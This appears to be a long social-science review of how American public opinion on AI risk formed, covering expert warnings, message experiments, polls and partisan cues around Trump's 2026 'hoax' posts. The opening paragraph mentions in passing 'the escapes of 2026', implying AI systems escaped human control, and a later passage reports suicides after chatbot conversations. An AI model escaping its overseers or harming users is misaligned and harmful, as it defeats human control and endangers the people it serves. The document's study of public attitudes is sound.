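When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what worried them most, only 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. Another 4% named the problem of keeping AI under human control, while 11% named malicious use and 7% named jobs. Some of the other 97% may still have considered extinction a real danger but worried more about something else, such as fraud. Fewer than 8% of those invited completed the survey. It took place two years before the escapes of 2026, so researchers' views may have changed.

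The public can hardly be taking its views from this optimistic majority. It might be taking them from the famous minority who warn about AI, because few people ever hear from an ordinary AI researcher. If so, the public's worries should resemble theirs. But Hinton and Coxon talk mostly about losing control of AI and about human extinction, whereas Pew's respondents more often described a loss of human abilities. One teacher feared that children would not develop curiosity or learn to solve problems. Expert warnings may have made people more uneasy about AI without passing on the experts' particular reasons, but a parent who has watched a child use a chatbot for homework could also start to worry about lost abilities without hearing from any expert.

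### Experiments on the message and the messenger

An experiment can separate the effect of who gives a warning from the effect of what they say, which surveys over time can't do. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) report an online experiment with 2,142 Americans about AI's effects on the environment. Some participants read that AI saves energy, others read that it consumes as much electricity as whole countries, and a comparison group read nothing. The researchers attributed each message to either a scientist or a news outlet. Everyone then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

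| Message | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI consumes a lot of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Each figure is the difference between a group's average and the average for people who read nothing. The message changed people's opinions a great deal, almost regardless of who delivered it. Of the many outcomes the researchers measured, only people's interest in buying an AI-enabled fridge clearly depended on who delivered the message.

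This is good evidence that a short text can change what people believe about an unfamiliar effect of AI, at least for a few minutes. It is weaker evidence that people don't care who is speaking. Both versions relied on scientists, since the news outlet was reporting their findings, and neither source had an obvious motive to mislead. The result might have been quite different if a company selling AI had given the same message.

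The negative message was only about energy, but it also made people about 10 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity. The positive message had no clear effect on those views. If the same pattern holds for other subjects, a warning about one danger could make people more suspicious of AI as a whole, while reassurance about one benefit would do little to calm them. The negative message lowered ratings of AI's environmental impact by 29 points but raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5 points. The positive message raised support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15 points, perhaps because it was largely about saving energy in buildings.

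In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) measured support for regulating AI after showing people messages about racial bias in automated decisions, job losses and the social effects of chatbots. They varied the content and source of the messages separately, so the experiment can show whether the effect of an argument for regulation depends on who makes it. AI already causes these harms or soon could, so the experiment doesn't test whether people would believe a scientist who warned of extinction.

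### Trust in companies and their warnings

In a June 2025 survey in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. A year later, large majorities of Americans told CBS News that AI companies were promoting the technology to give themselves more power and replace workers. Most people in Britain view AI firms negatively, although YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found tobacco and gambling firms far less popular.

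A distrusted speaker can still persuade people by saying something that seems to harm his own interests. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. She believes that a company head would warn the public half the time if it were, but only 5% of the time if it weren't, because warnings frighten customers. When he does warn, Bayes' rule gives her a new estimate:

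(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.71

She may instead think that warnings are good publicity because they make the product sound powerful, and that the speaker would give one 40% of the time even if there were no danger. Her estimate then rises only from 20% to 24%, because she no longer believes that the same warning from the same speaker goes against his interests.

Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI argue that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Axios replied that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened in conversations over several months. That makes it less likely that the warnings are purely marketing, but it doesn't show whether the fears are justified, and most of the public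 never hears those conversations.

The same reasoning may explain why reassurance from companies has achieved so little. If a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a product is dangerous, and that the company would call it safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 80% of the time if it weren't, then hearing the company call it safe lowers her estimate of the danger only to about 17%.

Coxon is harder to dismiss as a salesman because he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owned a stake in OpenAI, which he also criticised. Axios reported the forfeited shares only after his post had passed 115 million views, so they can't explain why it spread. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared it would have to in future.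 His warning was therefore partly a forecast of how companies would behave under pressure.

Cohen found that endorsements worked better when they went against a party's usual leanings. This gives some support for thinking that such warnings persuade, but the study asked students about welfare plans, not about AI.

### Attention and political weight

Even a believable warning may do little to make AI a political priority. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that three years of famous extinction warnings had led to no mass mobilization. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the pause letter and the extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when news outlets reported on young people who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. The share of people who told pollsters they were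 concerned about losing control of AI also changed little, staying at about 60%.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast technology can accelerate, and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. To find out what works better, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked that theme fourth of six.

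This method only ranks messages against one another. An extinction warning could come last and still make people more willing to sign a petition than no message at all. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no comparison group that saw no message. With only three messages per theme, one badly worded message can also pull down a theme's ranking, as happened with mental health. Even so, the ranking fits what Americans told Pew about AI, and it suggests that advocates who want voters to act would do better to start with jobs or children.

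The reaction to Coxon fits less well with the idea that people turn away from talk of extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks report a surge in public attention to AI risk after his post. But reading or sharing a post takes much less effort than writing to a representative, and attention can pass within weeks. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported on a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, before the September warnings. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Even among the 27% who considered human extinction from AI likely, more than nine in ten did not name it. If the September warnings made AI matter more to voters, and did not just increase news coverage, that 6% should have risen and stayed higher after the coverage died down.

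## What happened when party leaders took sides on AI

American party politics is the closest thing to a natural test of whether voters follow their leaders on AI. For years neither party had a settled position. Donald Trump then took an increasingly firm one, and in a September 2026 post he called fears about AI a hoax. In polls after the post, Republicans were much less worried about AI than Democrats, but much of that gap seems to have opened before it.

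### Before the parties had positions

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT existed and before voters could have learned a party line on AI. Of the 129 legislators' offices that responded from 44 states, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Most Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed more about what to do, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans favoring formal government regulation. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, so those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

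Jacobson and colleagues identify four triggers that can turn an AI bill into a partisan fight: how people define the problem, which policy tool the bill uses, who speaks for and against it, and which existing policy area it falls into. They traced these through AI laws in three states.

A 2019 Idaho bill covered software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, which opponents disputed. The Republican sponsor then agreed to drop a requirement to show that the software was free from bias, but kept a requirement to make its workings public. The legislature passed the bill unanimously. In Illinois, both parties backed a 2019 law that required employers to tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews, and to get their consent. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against requiring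 some employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired.

Colorado's 2021 bill on insurance pricing set insurers and chambers of commerce against civil rights and consumer groups, and passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill restricting facial recognition won some Republican support, including from people who had spoken against the insurance bill. Six academics supported the facial recognition bill, while none had testified on the insurance bill. But the bills also differed in subject and in the rules they imposed, so the academics may not be the reason for the Republican support. The study covered only bills that became law, and partisan fights may have been more common among those that failed.

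How well party predicted a legislator's position on an AI bill depended on which older argument the bill resembled. Party could predict positions very well on one bill and hardly at all on another, so a voter looking for a party cue on AI would not have found a consistent one.

Party also predicted little about the public's general worries about AI, even after ChatGPT's release. Clearer Thinking, which runs online psychology studies, found in October 2025 data that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans thought regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. That July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that 85% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans saw AI as a risk to society. Questions like these are unlikely to show a large partisan gap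 because most people in both parties give the same answer. They are also broad enough that a Democrat who fears for her job and a Republican who finds chatbots slightly creepy can both call AI a risk.

### Gaps inherited from older disputes

More specific questions do divide the parties, and the gap varies widely by subject. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,320 Americans in June and July 2026. The parties were only 5 points apart on whether AI would be bad for the country over the next ten years (41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans), and 9 points apart on whether it would harm privacy. The gap was 16 points on harm to jobs (66% and 50%), 21 on harm to the environment (58% and 37%), and 22 on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI (80% and 58%).

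The parties have argued about the environment and government regulation for decades. A Republican who dislikes environmental rules can apply that view to data centres without hearing any leader talk about AI. This fits the fourth trigger in the study of state legislators, which is the policy area an AI question falls into. It also means some of the partisan gap on AI comes from cues people absorbed long ago on other subjects.

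But Republicans view regulating AI differently from regulating business in general. In *National AI Toplines*, a November 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters published by the advocacy group Demand Progress (2025), 71% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans gave the same answer when asked what worried them more about regulating AI. When asked about regulating business in general, most Democrats gave one answer and most Republicans the other, and the parties were at least 34 points apart on each.

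A study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* found a clearer partisan division over who will gain and lose from AI. According to Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, Sophie Borwein and her colleagues asked about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs. They statistically grouped people with similar patterns of answers and found four types of belief. People who expected companies to replace workers and harm consumers favoured policies to delay or stop job losses, while more optimistic people preferred policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining.

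These beliefs tended to match people's existing political preferences, and the researchers concluded that politicians could easily exploit the division. We can't tell from a single survey whether people took the beliefs from their party or from their own views about business and work. The result is consistent with the small gaps in general concern, since two people can be equally uneasy about AI and still disagree about whether the government should protect existing jobs. In spring 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Part of this gap may exist because Democrats and Republicans often do different kinds of work.

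### Blocking state AI laws

Republican voters had an early chance to follow Trump on AI in the debate over preemption, which would block states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. The Senate rejected a preemption rule 99 to 1 in summer 2025, but some Republicans in Congress tried again that autumn with White House support. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

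Shortly before the order, the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*, conducted with YouGov, asked voters whether Congress should add preemption to a military spending bill. Overall, 57% opposed the idea and 19% supported it. Trump's voters opposed it by 43% to 25%, and Kamala Harris's 2024 voters by 70% to 14%. The institute itself argues against preemption, and some respondents may have objected to attaching an unrelated measure to a spending bill. But the institute had also found opposition of about three to one in June, so months of pressure from the White House and its allies don't seem to have won over the public.

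Trump's voters had not adopted his position, though they may have been somewhat drawn to it. About 32% of them were unsure, twice the share among Harris voters. Zaller's model would predict this hesitation, because nearly every Republican senator had voted against preemption a few months before the White House pushed for it again. Trump's voters may also have been unsure because they generally disliked both regulation and federal interference, and couldn't tell which dislike applied.

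Many people apparently want national AI rules but don't want the federal government to preempt state rules in the meantime. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked who should take the lead on regulating AI. Democrats chose the federal government over state governments by 57% to 15%, and Republicans did so by 47% to 15%.

### The "hoax" posts

By mid-September 2026, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and calls by company heads for a slowdown had been widely reported. On Monday 14 September, Trump responded with a series of social media posts, described in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX". He claimed that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that only China was happy about the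 conspiracy against AI and data centres.

Trump had long opposed strict AI rules, but according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), he began treating the subject as a fight between his movement and its enemies. He accused Democrats of stoking panic about AI, and listed it with climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Under Zaller's resistance axiom, this could matter a great deal because it gave Republicans who knew nothing about AI safety a reason to see the warnings as something Democrats believed.

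That afternoon Trump phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference, and told the audience over the speaker that robots would not take over. On 19 September he repeated the hoax claim and blamed it on "Radical Left" Democrats, according to *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026).

More than a dozen Republicans in Congress disagreed with Trump and told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis said "It's not a hoax", and Senator Kevin Cramer called Trump's view "the least popular position in America". Some of the critics, such as Representative Ralph Norman, had stayed close to Trump on most other issues. House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump, who he said was dismissing only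 predictions that everyone would be dead in ten years.

The dispute also reached Trump's MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and still one of the movement's best-known voices, joined Bernie Sanders at an event to call for curbs on AI. Javaid and Huo (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, note that the two men's policy proposals differed widely. A listener could have learned from them that worrying about AI was acceptable on both the left and the right, but not which bill to support.

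Republican voters heard their president disagree with many other Republicans about AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders agreed the issue was urgent but had no common plan. Because Republican leaders were divided, Zaller's model predicts a relatively small partisan gap and mixed feelings among Republicans who follow politics.

### Polls before and after the posts

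The posts can't have caused a gap that existed before 14 September, so the table sorts the main polls by date. The New York Times/Siena results come from Stan, and the AP-NORC results come from Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

| Date | Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the posts** | | | | | |
| 16 June–19 July | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
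| 16 June–19 July | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Oppose new data centres in their area | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| Published 15 September | New York Times/Siena | Oppose data centres to power AI | 75% | 47% | 28 |
| **After the posts** | | | | | |
| 18–21 September | Economist/YouGov | Risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |

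The New York Times/Siena results came out the morning after Trump's first posts, so the interviews can hardly have captured any reaction to them. The results show a wide gap on data centres, but almost half of Republican voters still opposed something Trump had promoted enthusiastically. The UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), published on the day of the posts, found that Republicans opposed a data centre in their own community by 52% to 18%, and that even the strongest MAGA supporters opposed one by 42% to 25%.

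After the posts, the gaps between the parties were about as wide as the widest ones before them. Each poll asked a different question, however, so this comparison can't rule out an effect. The 22-point gap in the AP-NORC poll is compatible with a large effect or none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the same poll in August had found 74% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans saying AI was developing too fast. Both parties would then have risen by 2 points, which would suggest the posts had no effect on the gap. If the August figures had been 70% and 68%, Democrats would have risen by 6 points and Republicans fallen by 14, which would suggest a large effect.

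The Economist/YouGov poll included a question about the risks of harm from AI in late August, before the warnings and the posts. But its sample was 1,592 adult citizens in August and 1,401 registered voters in September. Registered voters tend to be older and more interested in politics than other citizens, so a difference between the two polls could come from the change in sample.

Trump clearly had not persuaded his party on whether the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted it to, and Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, put the share of all adults at about eight in ten. This was at least ten days after Trump wrote that a strong president was all the control AI needed. Some Republicans may have agreed with him and still said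 yes because they thought he was already keeping AI under control. The parties differed more on whether the government should prioritise limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries, which again are older disputes.

### Estimating the effect of a cue

To estimate what a leader's statement did, researchers can ask an identical question before and after it and compare how far each party's voters moved:

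effect = (Republicans after − Republicans before) − (Democrats after − Democrats before)

Subtracting the Democrats' change from the Republicans' removes the effect of anything that moved both parties equally, such as a new product or a frightening news story. On a question about worry, a negative result means Republicans became less worried relative to Democrats.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same questions in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, and 1,241 people answered both times. Both rounds came before the posts, so they show how opinion within each party was changing until then.

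| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Republican change minus Democratic change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% → 80% | 53% → 58% | +2 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 57% → 69% | 39% → 54% | +3 |
| AI will be bad for the country | 45% → 41% | 38% → 36% | +2 |

The two parties moved almost in parallel. Republican opposition to local data centres rose by 15 points in about four months, while President Trump was championing them. That is hard to explain if Republican voters were taking their view of data centres from him. He could still have had a modest effect, because the margin of error on the differences in the last column is about 10 points, or somewhat less since most respondents answered both times.

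Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that AI's net favourability rose between September and 1–5 October, from −1 to +15 among Republicans and from −9 to +1 among all adults. Net favourability is the percentage with a favourable view of AI minus the percentage with an unfavourable one. At first sight, Trump seems to have won his voters back.

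A rough estimate is possible without separate figures for Democrats. If each poll questioned 1,000 people, 400 of them Republicans, and the total rose by 10 points while Republicans rose by 16, everyone else must have risen by about 6 (0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × 6 = 10). The estimated effect is the difference between the two groups, about 10 points in Trump's favour. But with samples of that size, the margin of error is about 17 points either way, so the true effect could easily be zero. If the September interviews took place after the first posts, the comparison would also miss any immediate reaction to them.

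The rise looks less impressive beside the figure for December 2025, when Republicans' net favourability was +17, slightly higher than in October 2026. The September figure may therefore have been unusually low. Perhaps the warnings frightened Republicans for a few weeks and Trump calmed them. Their alarm might also have faded without him, as concern about extinction seems to have done after the warnings of 2023, or the September sample may have included more sceptical Republicans than usual. Views of AI also improved among people who weren't Republicans, which Trump is unlikely to have caused.

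Over longer periods, the parties have moved much further relative to each other. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI (Tech Brew, 2025). By June 2025 that difference had disappeared (Pew Research Center, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). The Republican share had fallen by 9 points since 2023, to 50%, while the Democratic share had risen by about 7, to 51%. The formula gives a relative shift of −9 − 7, or about −16 points.

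YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found a similar shift by ideology. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. The conservative figure went from 3 points above the liberal one to 17 points below it, a change of −20 points.

These large shifts fit the idea that Republicans and conservatives became less worried about AI as Trump embraced it. But he also returned to the White House in January 2025, and people often worry less about the country when their own party is in charge. Zaller's figures on the budget deficit reversed in much the same way when the presidency changed parties.

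The formula also can't show which side changed its views because of the leader. In YouGov's results, almost all the change was among liberals. The result of −20 could mean that Trump kept conservatives' worry from rising along with everyone else's. It could also mean that liberals became more suspicious of AI because they saw Trump and wealthy technology executives promoting it, much as Republicans seem to have reacted against Democrats on climate change.

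### Why the September warnings confuse the test

The calculation assumes that without the cue, both parties would have changed by the same amount. That assumption is doubtful for September 2026. ABC News reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development two days before Trump's posts, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea over the same weekend.

Democrats and Republicans probably reacted differently to those warnings. Earlier that summer, *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, tested the message that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. If the September warnings raised concern by 12 points among Democrats and 4 among Republicans (invented numbers), the formula would give −8 even if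 nobody had read Trump's posts.

Engagious also found that people supported its six proposed policies, such as a "kill switch" for AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So a leader who convinces voters that the danger is a hoax may do little to reduce their support for rules.

Morris (2026) reported in *Poll* on 23 September that Trump's approval among Republicans had fallen by 11 points in a month. Republicans who had lost confidence in him may have paid less attention to what he wrote about AI, so data from September may understate the influence he had when he was more popular.

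Some unhappy Republicans may also have stopped calling themselves Republicans, which could look like a cue effect. Suppose 50 of 100 Republicans are worried about AI, and 10 of the worried ones leave the party. The share of Republicans who are worried then falls from 50% to 44% without anyone changing their mind. A panel study avoids this problem if it keeps people in the party group they started in.

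A randomized experiment would deal with all of these difficulties. Researchers could show one group of Republicans Trump's claim that AI risk is a hoax, a second group Tillis's reply, a third group both, and a fourth group neither. None of the polls above randomly varied what people heard from party leaders, so they can't isolate the influence of Trump or his Republican critics. Even an experiment would probably underestimate Trump's influence now, because many Republicans already know his view.

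### Whether attentive voters are further apart

The published results of these polls don't show the gap between Democrats and Republicans at each level of political awareness, so they can't be used to check for the polarization pattern. Navigator Research found that 71% of active news consumers were hearing negative stories about AI, compared with 60% of passive ones. That fits Zaller's reception axiom, but it doesn't show whether attentive Democrats and Republicans accept different messages.

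The comparison also needs a large sample. If a poll included 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans and each party were split into three levels of awareness, the margin of error on the gap between the parties would be about 11 points at any one level. The margin of error on the difference between the gaps at the highest and lowest levels would be about 15 points. An ordinary national poll would therefore detect only a very large polarization pattern.

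Pollsters have more often divided Republicans by their attachment to Trump. In May 2026, *Poll* (2026) reported that MAGA supporters among Trump's voters split 42% to 42% between making AI safe and developing it as fast as possible to beat China. Among his other voters, 54% put safety first. In both this poll and the UMass poll, the people most attached to Trump held views closest to his. Attachment isn't the same as awareness, though. Barber and Pope found that people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow Trump, so his influence on opinion about AI might be strongest among devoted supporters who pay little attention to the details.

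Some of his later cues may not have reached many people. He held a meeting with technology companies at which he argued that they should regulate themselves, and signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". In early October, 59% of Americans told Navigator Research that they had heard little or nothing about this.

### Which party people trust on AI

Party cues work better when people trust the party, but the parties have had similar levels of public trust on AI, and many people trust neither. The NBC News figures in the table come from The Washington Times (2026), the April figures from Fox News (2026), and the New York Times/Siena figures from Rothschild.

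| Date (2026) | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | NBC News | 19% | 20% | 24% saw little difference |
| 17–20 April | Fox News | 51% | 46% | |
| Published 15 September | New York Times/Siena | 40% | 42% | |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC | 23% | 21% | 39% trusted neither |
| 1–5 October | Navigator Research | 32% | 23% | 44% trusted neither or were unsure |

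The percentages vary mainly because some polls encouraged people to pick a party and others let them reject both. The Democrats' 9-point lead in October may reflect the poll's wording rather than Trump's posts, because it asked about trust in "Trump and Republicans", and Trump was more unpopular than his party on AI. In late September, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI, according to Ortutay and Sanders, but only 23% trusted the Democrats more than the Republicans. Many people who disliked Trump's approach therefore did not think the Democrats had a better one.

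On AI, 44% of respondents trusted neither party or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy. This may be why party cues have had less effect on AI than on those subjects, where most people already side with a party. If one party gained a reputation for handling AI well, its leaders' statements would influence opinion more than either party's statements did in September 2026.

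## Sources of concern other than national leaders

Many Americans trust neither party on AI, and many were uneasy about it before party leaders had said much. Their concern may have come from their jobs, their own use of AI, films, friends, their values, or data center construction nearby.

### The case that concern came first

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance* (O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) reports that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had found strong public support for managing AI carefully by 2019, before either major US party had a prominent position on it. A 2017 European Commission survey had found the same. But few people would oppose careful management, and in the paper’s 2021 survey of Americans, government regulation got less support than careful management did.

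People's unprompted thoughts are better evidence. In March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 American adults what first came to mind when they thought about AI (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). Almost half gave neutral answers, most often "robots". Another 13% described a danger and only 9% a benefit. News coverage was more positive. Of 114 stories about AI from major American newspapers and television networks between March and October 2020, 55% presented it as a tool of progress and 33% as something that might get out of control. If people had simply repeated the news, more of them should have mentioned benefits than dangers. However, only 56 people, about 3%, mentioned AI taking over or ending the world.

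Opinion also changed outside the United States. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covers 32 countries and reports only one sudden shift in attitudes, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT arrived. A shift on that scale is hard to attribute to American party leaders. Experts' warnings might explain it, because they made news around the world in 2023.

This is a good case that party leaders did not create the original unease. It doesn't show where the unease came from, or whether the same sources explain why concern has grown since.

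### Work and the fear of losing it

People may care about job losses without a party telling them to. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports on a spring 2024 survey in 11 countries that described scenarios in which AI affected employment differently. Support for strict rules on AI at work was highest when firms cut jobs without making extra profit, and much lower when AI also created new jobs. Left-wing respondents preferred stricter rules than right-wing ones, but the scenario mattered more than ideology. Supporters of the radical right reacted to it as strongly as anyone else.

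In that survey, though, the researchers told people what would happen to jobs. If people outside a survey got that prediction from their own workplaces, we would expect views on AI to differ by occupation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, looked for such differences among 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Occupation did not significantly predict whether people thought AI needed regulation, but the risk they saw in AI did. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in all kinds of work share the worry about jobs. Another possibility is that most of the worry comes from what people hear rather than from what happens to them at work. Broad occupational groups might also hide differences, for example between translators and surgeons.

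Dreksler and colleagues reviewed surveys up to early 2025 and found that most people in North America and Europe did not expect AI to replace them in their jobs within the next few years, although people generally thought it would increase unemployment. People who feel safe at work but expect unemployment to rise probably got that expectation from the news, a politician or a friend.

People can also fear losing more than their pay. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Only about a quarter of workers were motivated mainly by money. A third valued the job for its own sake, nearly a quarter for its social side, and 17% for the status it gave them. One in five would keep working even if offered 120% of their salary to stop. These motives were about equally common in white-collar and blue-collar jobs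 and at all income levels, which may be one reason occupation predicts so little about people's views on AI.

People's jobs can create differences between the parties without any cue from a leader. In early 2026, 30% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans said they frequently used AI at work, according to *The Politics of AI*, which uses a Gallup panel of workers. Once the researchers accounted for education, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. When they also compared people in the same occupations and industries, Republicans were more likely to use AI frequently. Democrats more often have the kinds of jobs in which people use AI. The study measures use rather than opinion, but differences in occupation might also explain part of the partisan gap in worry about jobs.

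### Using AI

Democrats and Republicans use AI about equally often overall. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey, 16% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans used it almost every day, while 20% and 19% never used it. How often people use AI therefore can't explain much of the disagreement between the parties.

Familiarity doesn't reliably reassure people either. In the same survey, only 15% of adults under 30 never used AI, compared with 34% of those aged 65 and over. Yet in Pew's surveys since 2024, concern has risen most among young adults. The reason may be bad experiences with AI, or simply that they have more years of work ahead of them.

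People can like AI and still want rules for it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that Americans who expected to benefit from AI were much more willing to see it used, but this expectation had far less influence on whether they wanted it regulated. City dwellers, people with higher incomes and people in analytical jobs expected more benefit for themselves and were also more likely to favour regulation. Ipsos found in its 2026 survey that excitement and nervousness about AI were almost equally common worldwide, and that the same people often felt both.

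### Films, news and conversation

In the March 2020 survey, 11% of people mentioned science fiction when asked about AI. The *Terminator* films came up 35 times and *Star Trek*, which has a friendlier android, five times. But people who watched a lot of science fiction were no more likely than others to describe AI as dangerous. Among the 1,205 people surveyed again that autumn, science fiction viewing did not predict how their support for AI had changed.

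Films could still have an influence. Almost everyone knows roughly what happens in *The Terminator*, including people who never watch science fiction. If the film has made the whole country slightly more nervous about AI, comparing fans with everyone else would not show the effect.

Talking about technology had no clear overall effect on support for AI either, but its effect depended on what else people watched and read. The table shows predicted support for AI in autumn 2020, on a scale from 0 to 4, from the researchers' statistical model, which accounts for each person's earlier view.

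| | Seldom talk about technology | Often talk about technology |
|---|---|---|
| Seldom watch science fiction | 2.59 | 2.48 |
| Often watch science fiction | 2.65 | 1.77 |
| Seldom follow technology news | 2.39 | 2.28 |
| Often follow technology news | 2.36 | 2.70 |

Conversation seems to have strengthened whatever impression people brought to it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that fans may talk more about menacing machines than helpful ones, because menacing ones make better drama. However, these combined effects explained less than one percentage point of the variation in people's later views. The average person watched science fiction only a few times a month, so the figure of 1.77 describes an unusual group.

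The clearest result was that people who followed technology news almost every day became more favourable to AI than people who seldom followed it, by about a third of a point. Zaller's model would predict this, because news coverage was mostly positive at the time. The result also counts against the idea that opinion formed independently. If favourable coverage made people more supportive in 2020, unfavourable coverage could have made them more worried since.

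Kertzer and Zeitzoff's *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy* (2017) compared the influence of ordinary people with that of leaders more directly. They were interested in cases where leaders agree but the public is divided. In July 2014, during fighting between Israel and Hamas in Gaza, leaders of both American parties supported Israel, and the Senate unanimously passed a resolution blaming Hamas. Yet Gallup found that 65% of Republicans but only 31% of Democrats considered Israel's actions justified.

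The Weatherhead Center's *Elite Cues or Social Cues* describes five survey experiments that Kertzer and Zeitzoff ran with about 4,500 American adults between 2014 and 2016. Participants read an invented news article about a foreign policy proposal, such as sending more American forces to Asia in response to China. The researchers varied whether politicians supported the proposal and what other people taking the survey supposedly thought of it. Support consistently rose when participants learned that others were in favour and fell when they learned that others were against. Cues from politicians affected support on some issues but not others, and had less influence on Trump voters and people who distrusted the government. In the published article, Kertzer and Zeitzoff concluded that cues from peers are at least as strong as cues from political elites. But people's existing views on military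 force and America's role in the world mattered far more than either.

Participants in these experiments saw what amounts to a poll result and didn't talk to anyone, so the experiments are better evidence about the influence of published polls than about conversation. They suggest that seeing a headline that most Americans fear AI could make more Americans fear it. People also have older and firmer views about war than about AI, so cues may change their views on AI more easily.

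People who get their opinions from friends may still be influenced by leaders, because a leader may have persuaded those friends. Suppose a senator's speech persuades ten people in a town, and each of them persuades one friend who didn't hear the speech. If a researcher asked all 20 what changed their minds, half would credit a friend, although every change began with the senator.

### Values

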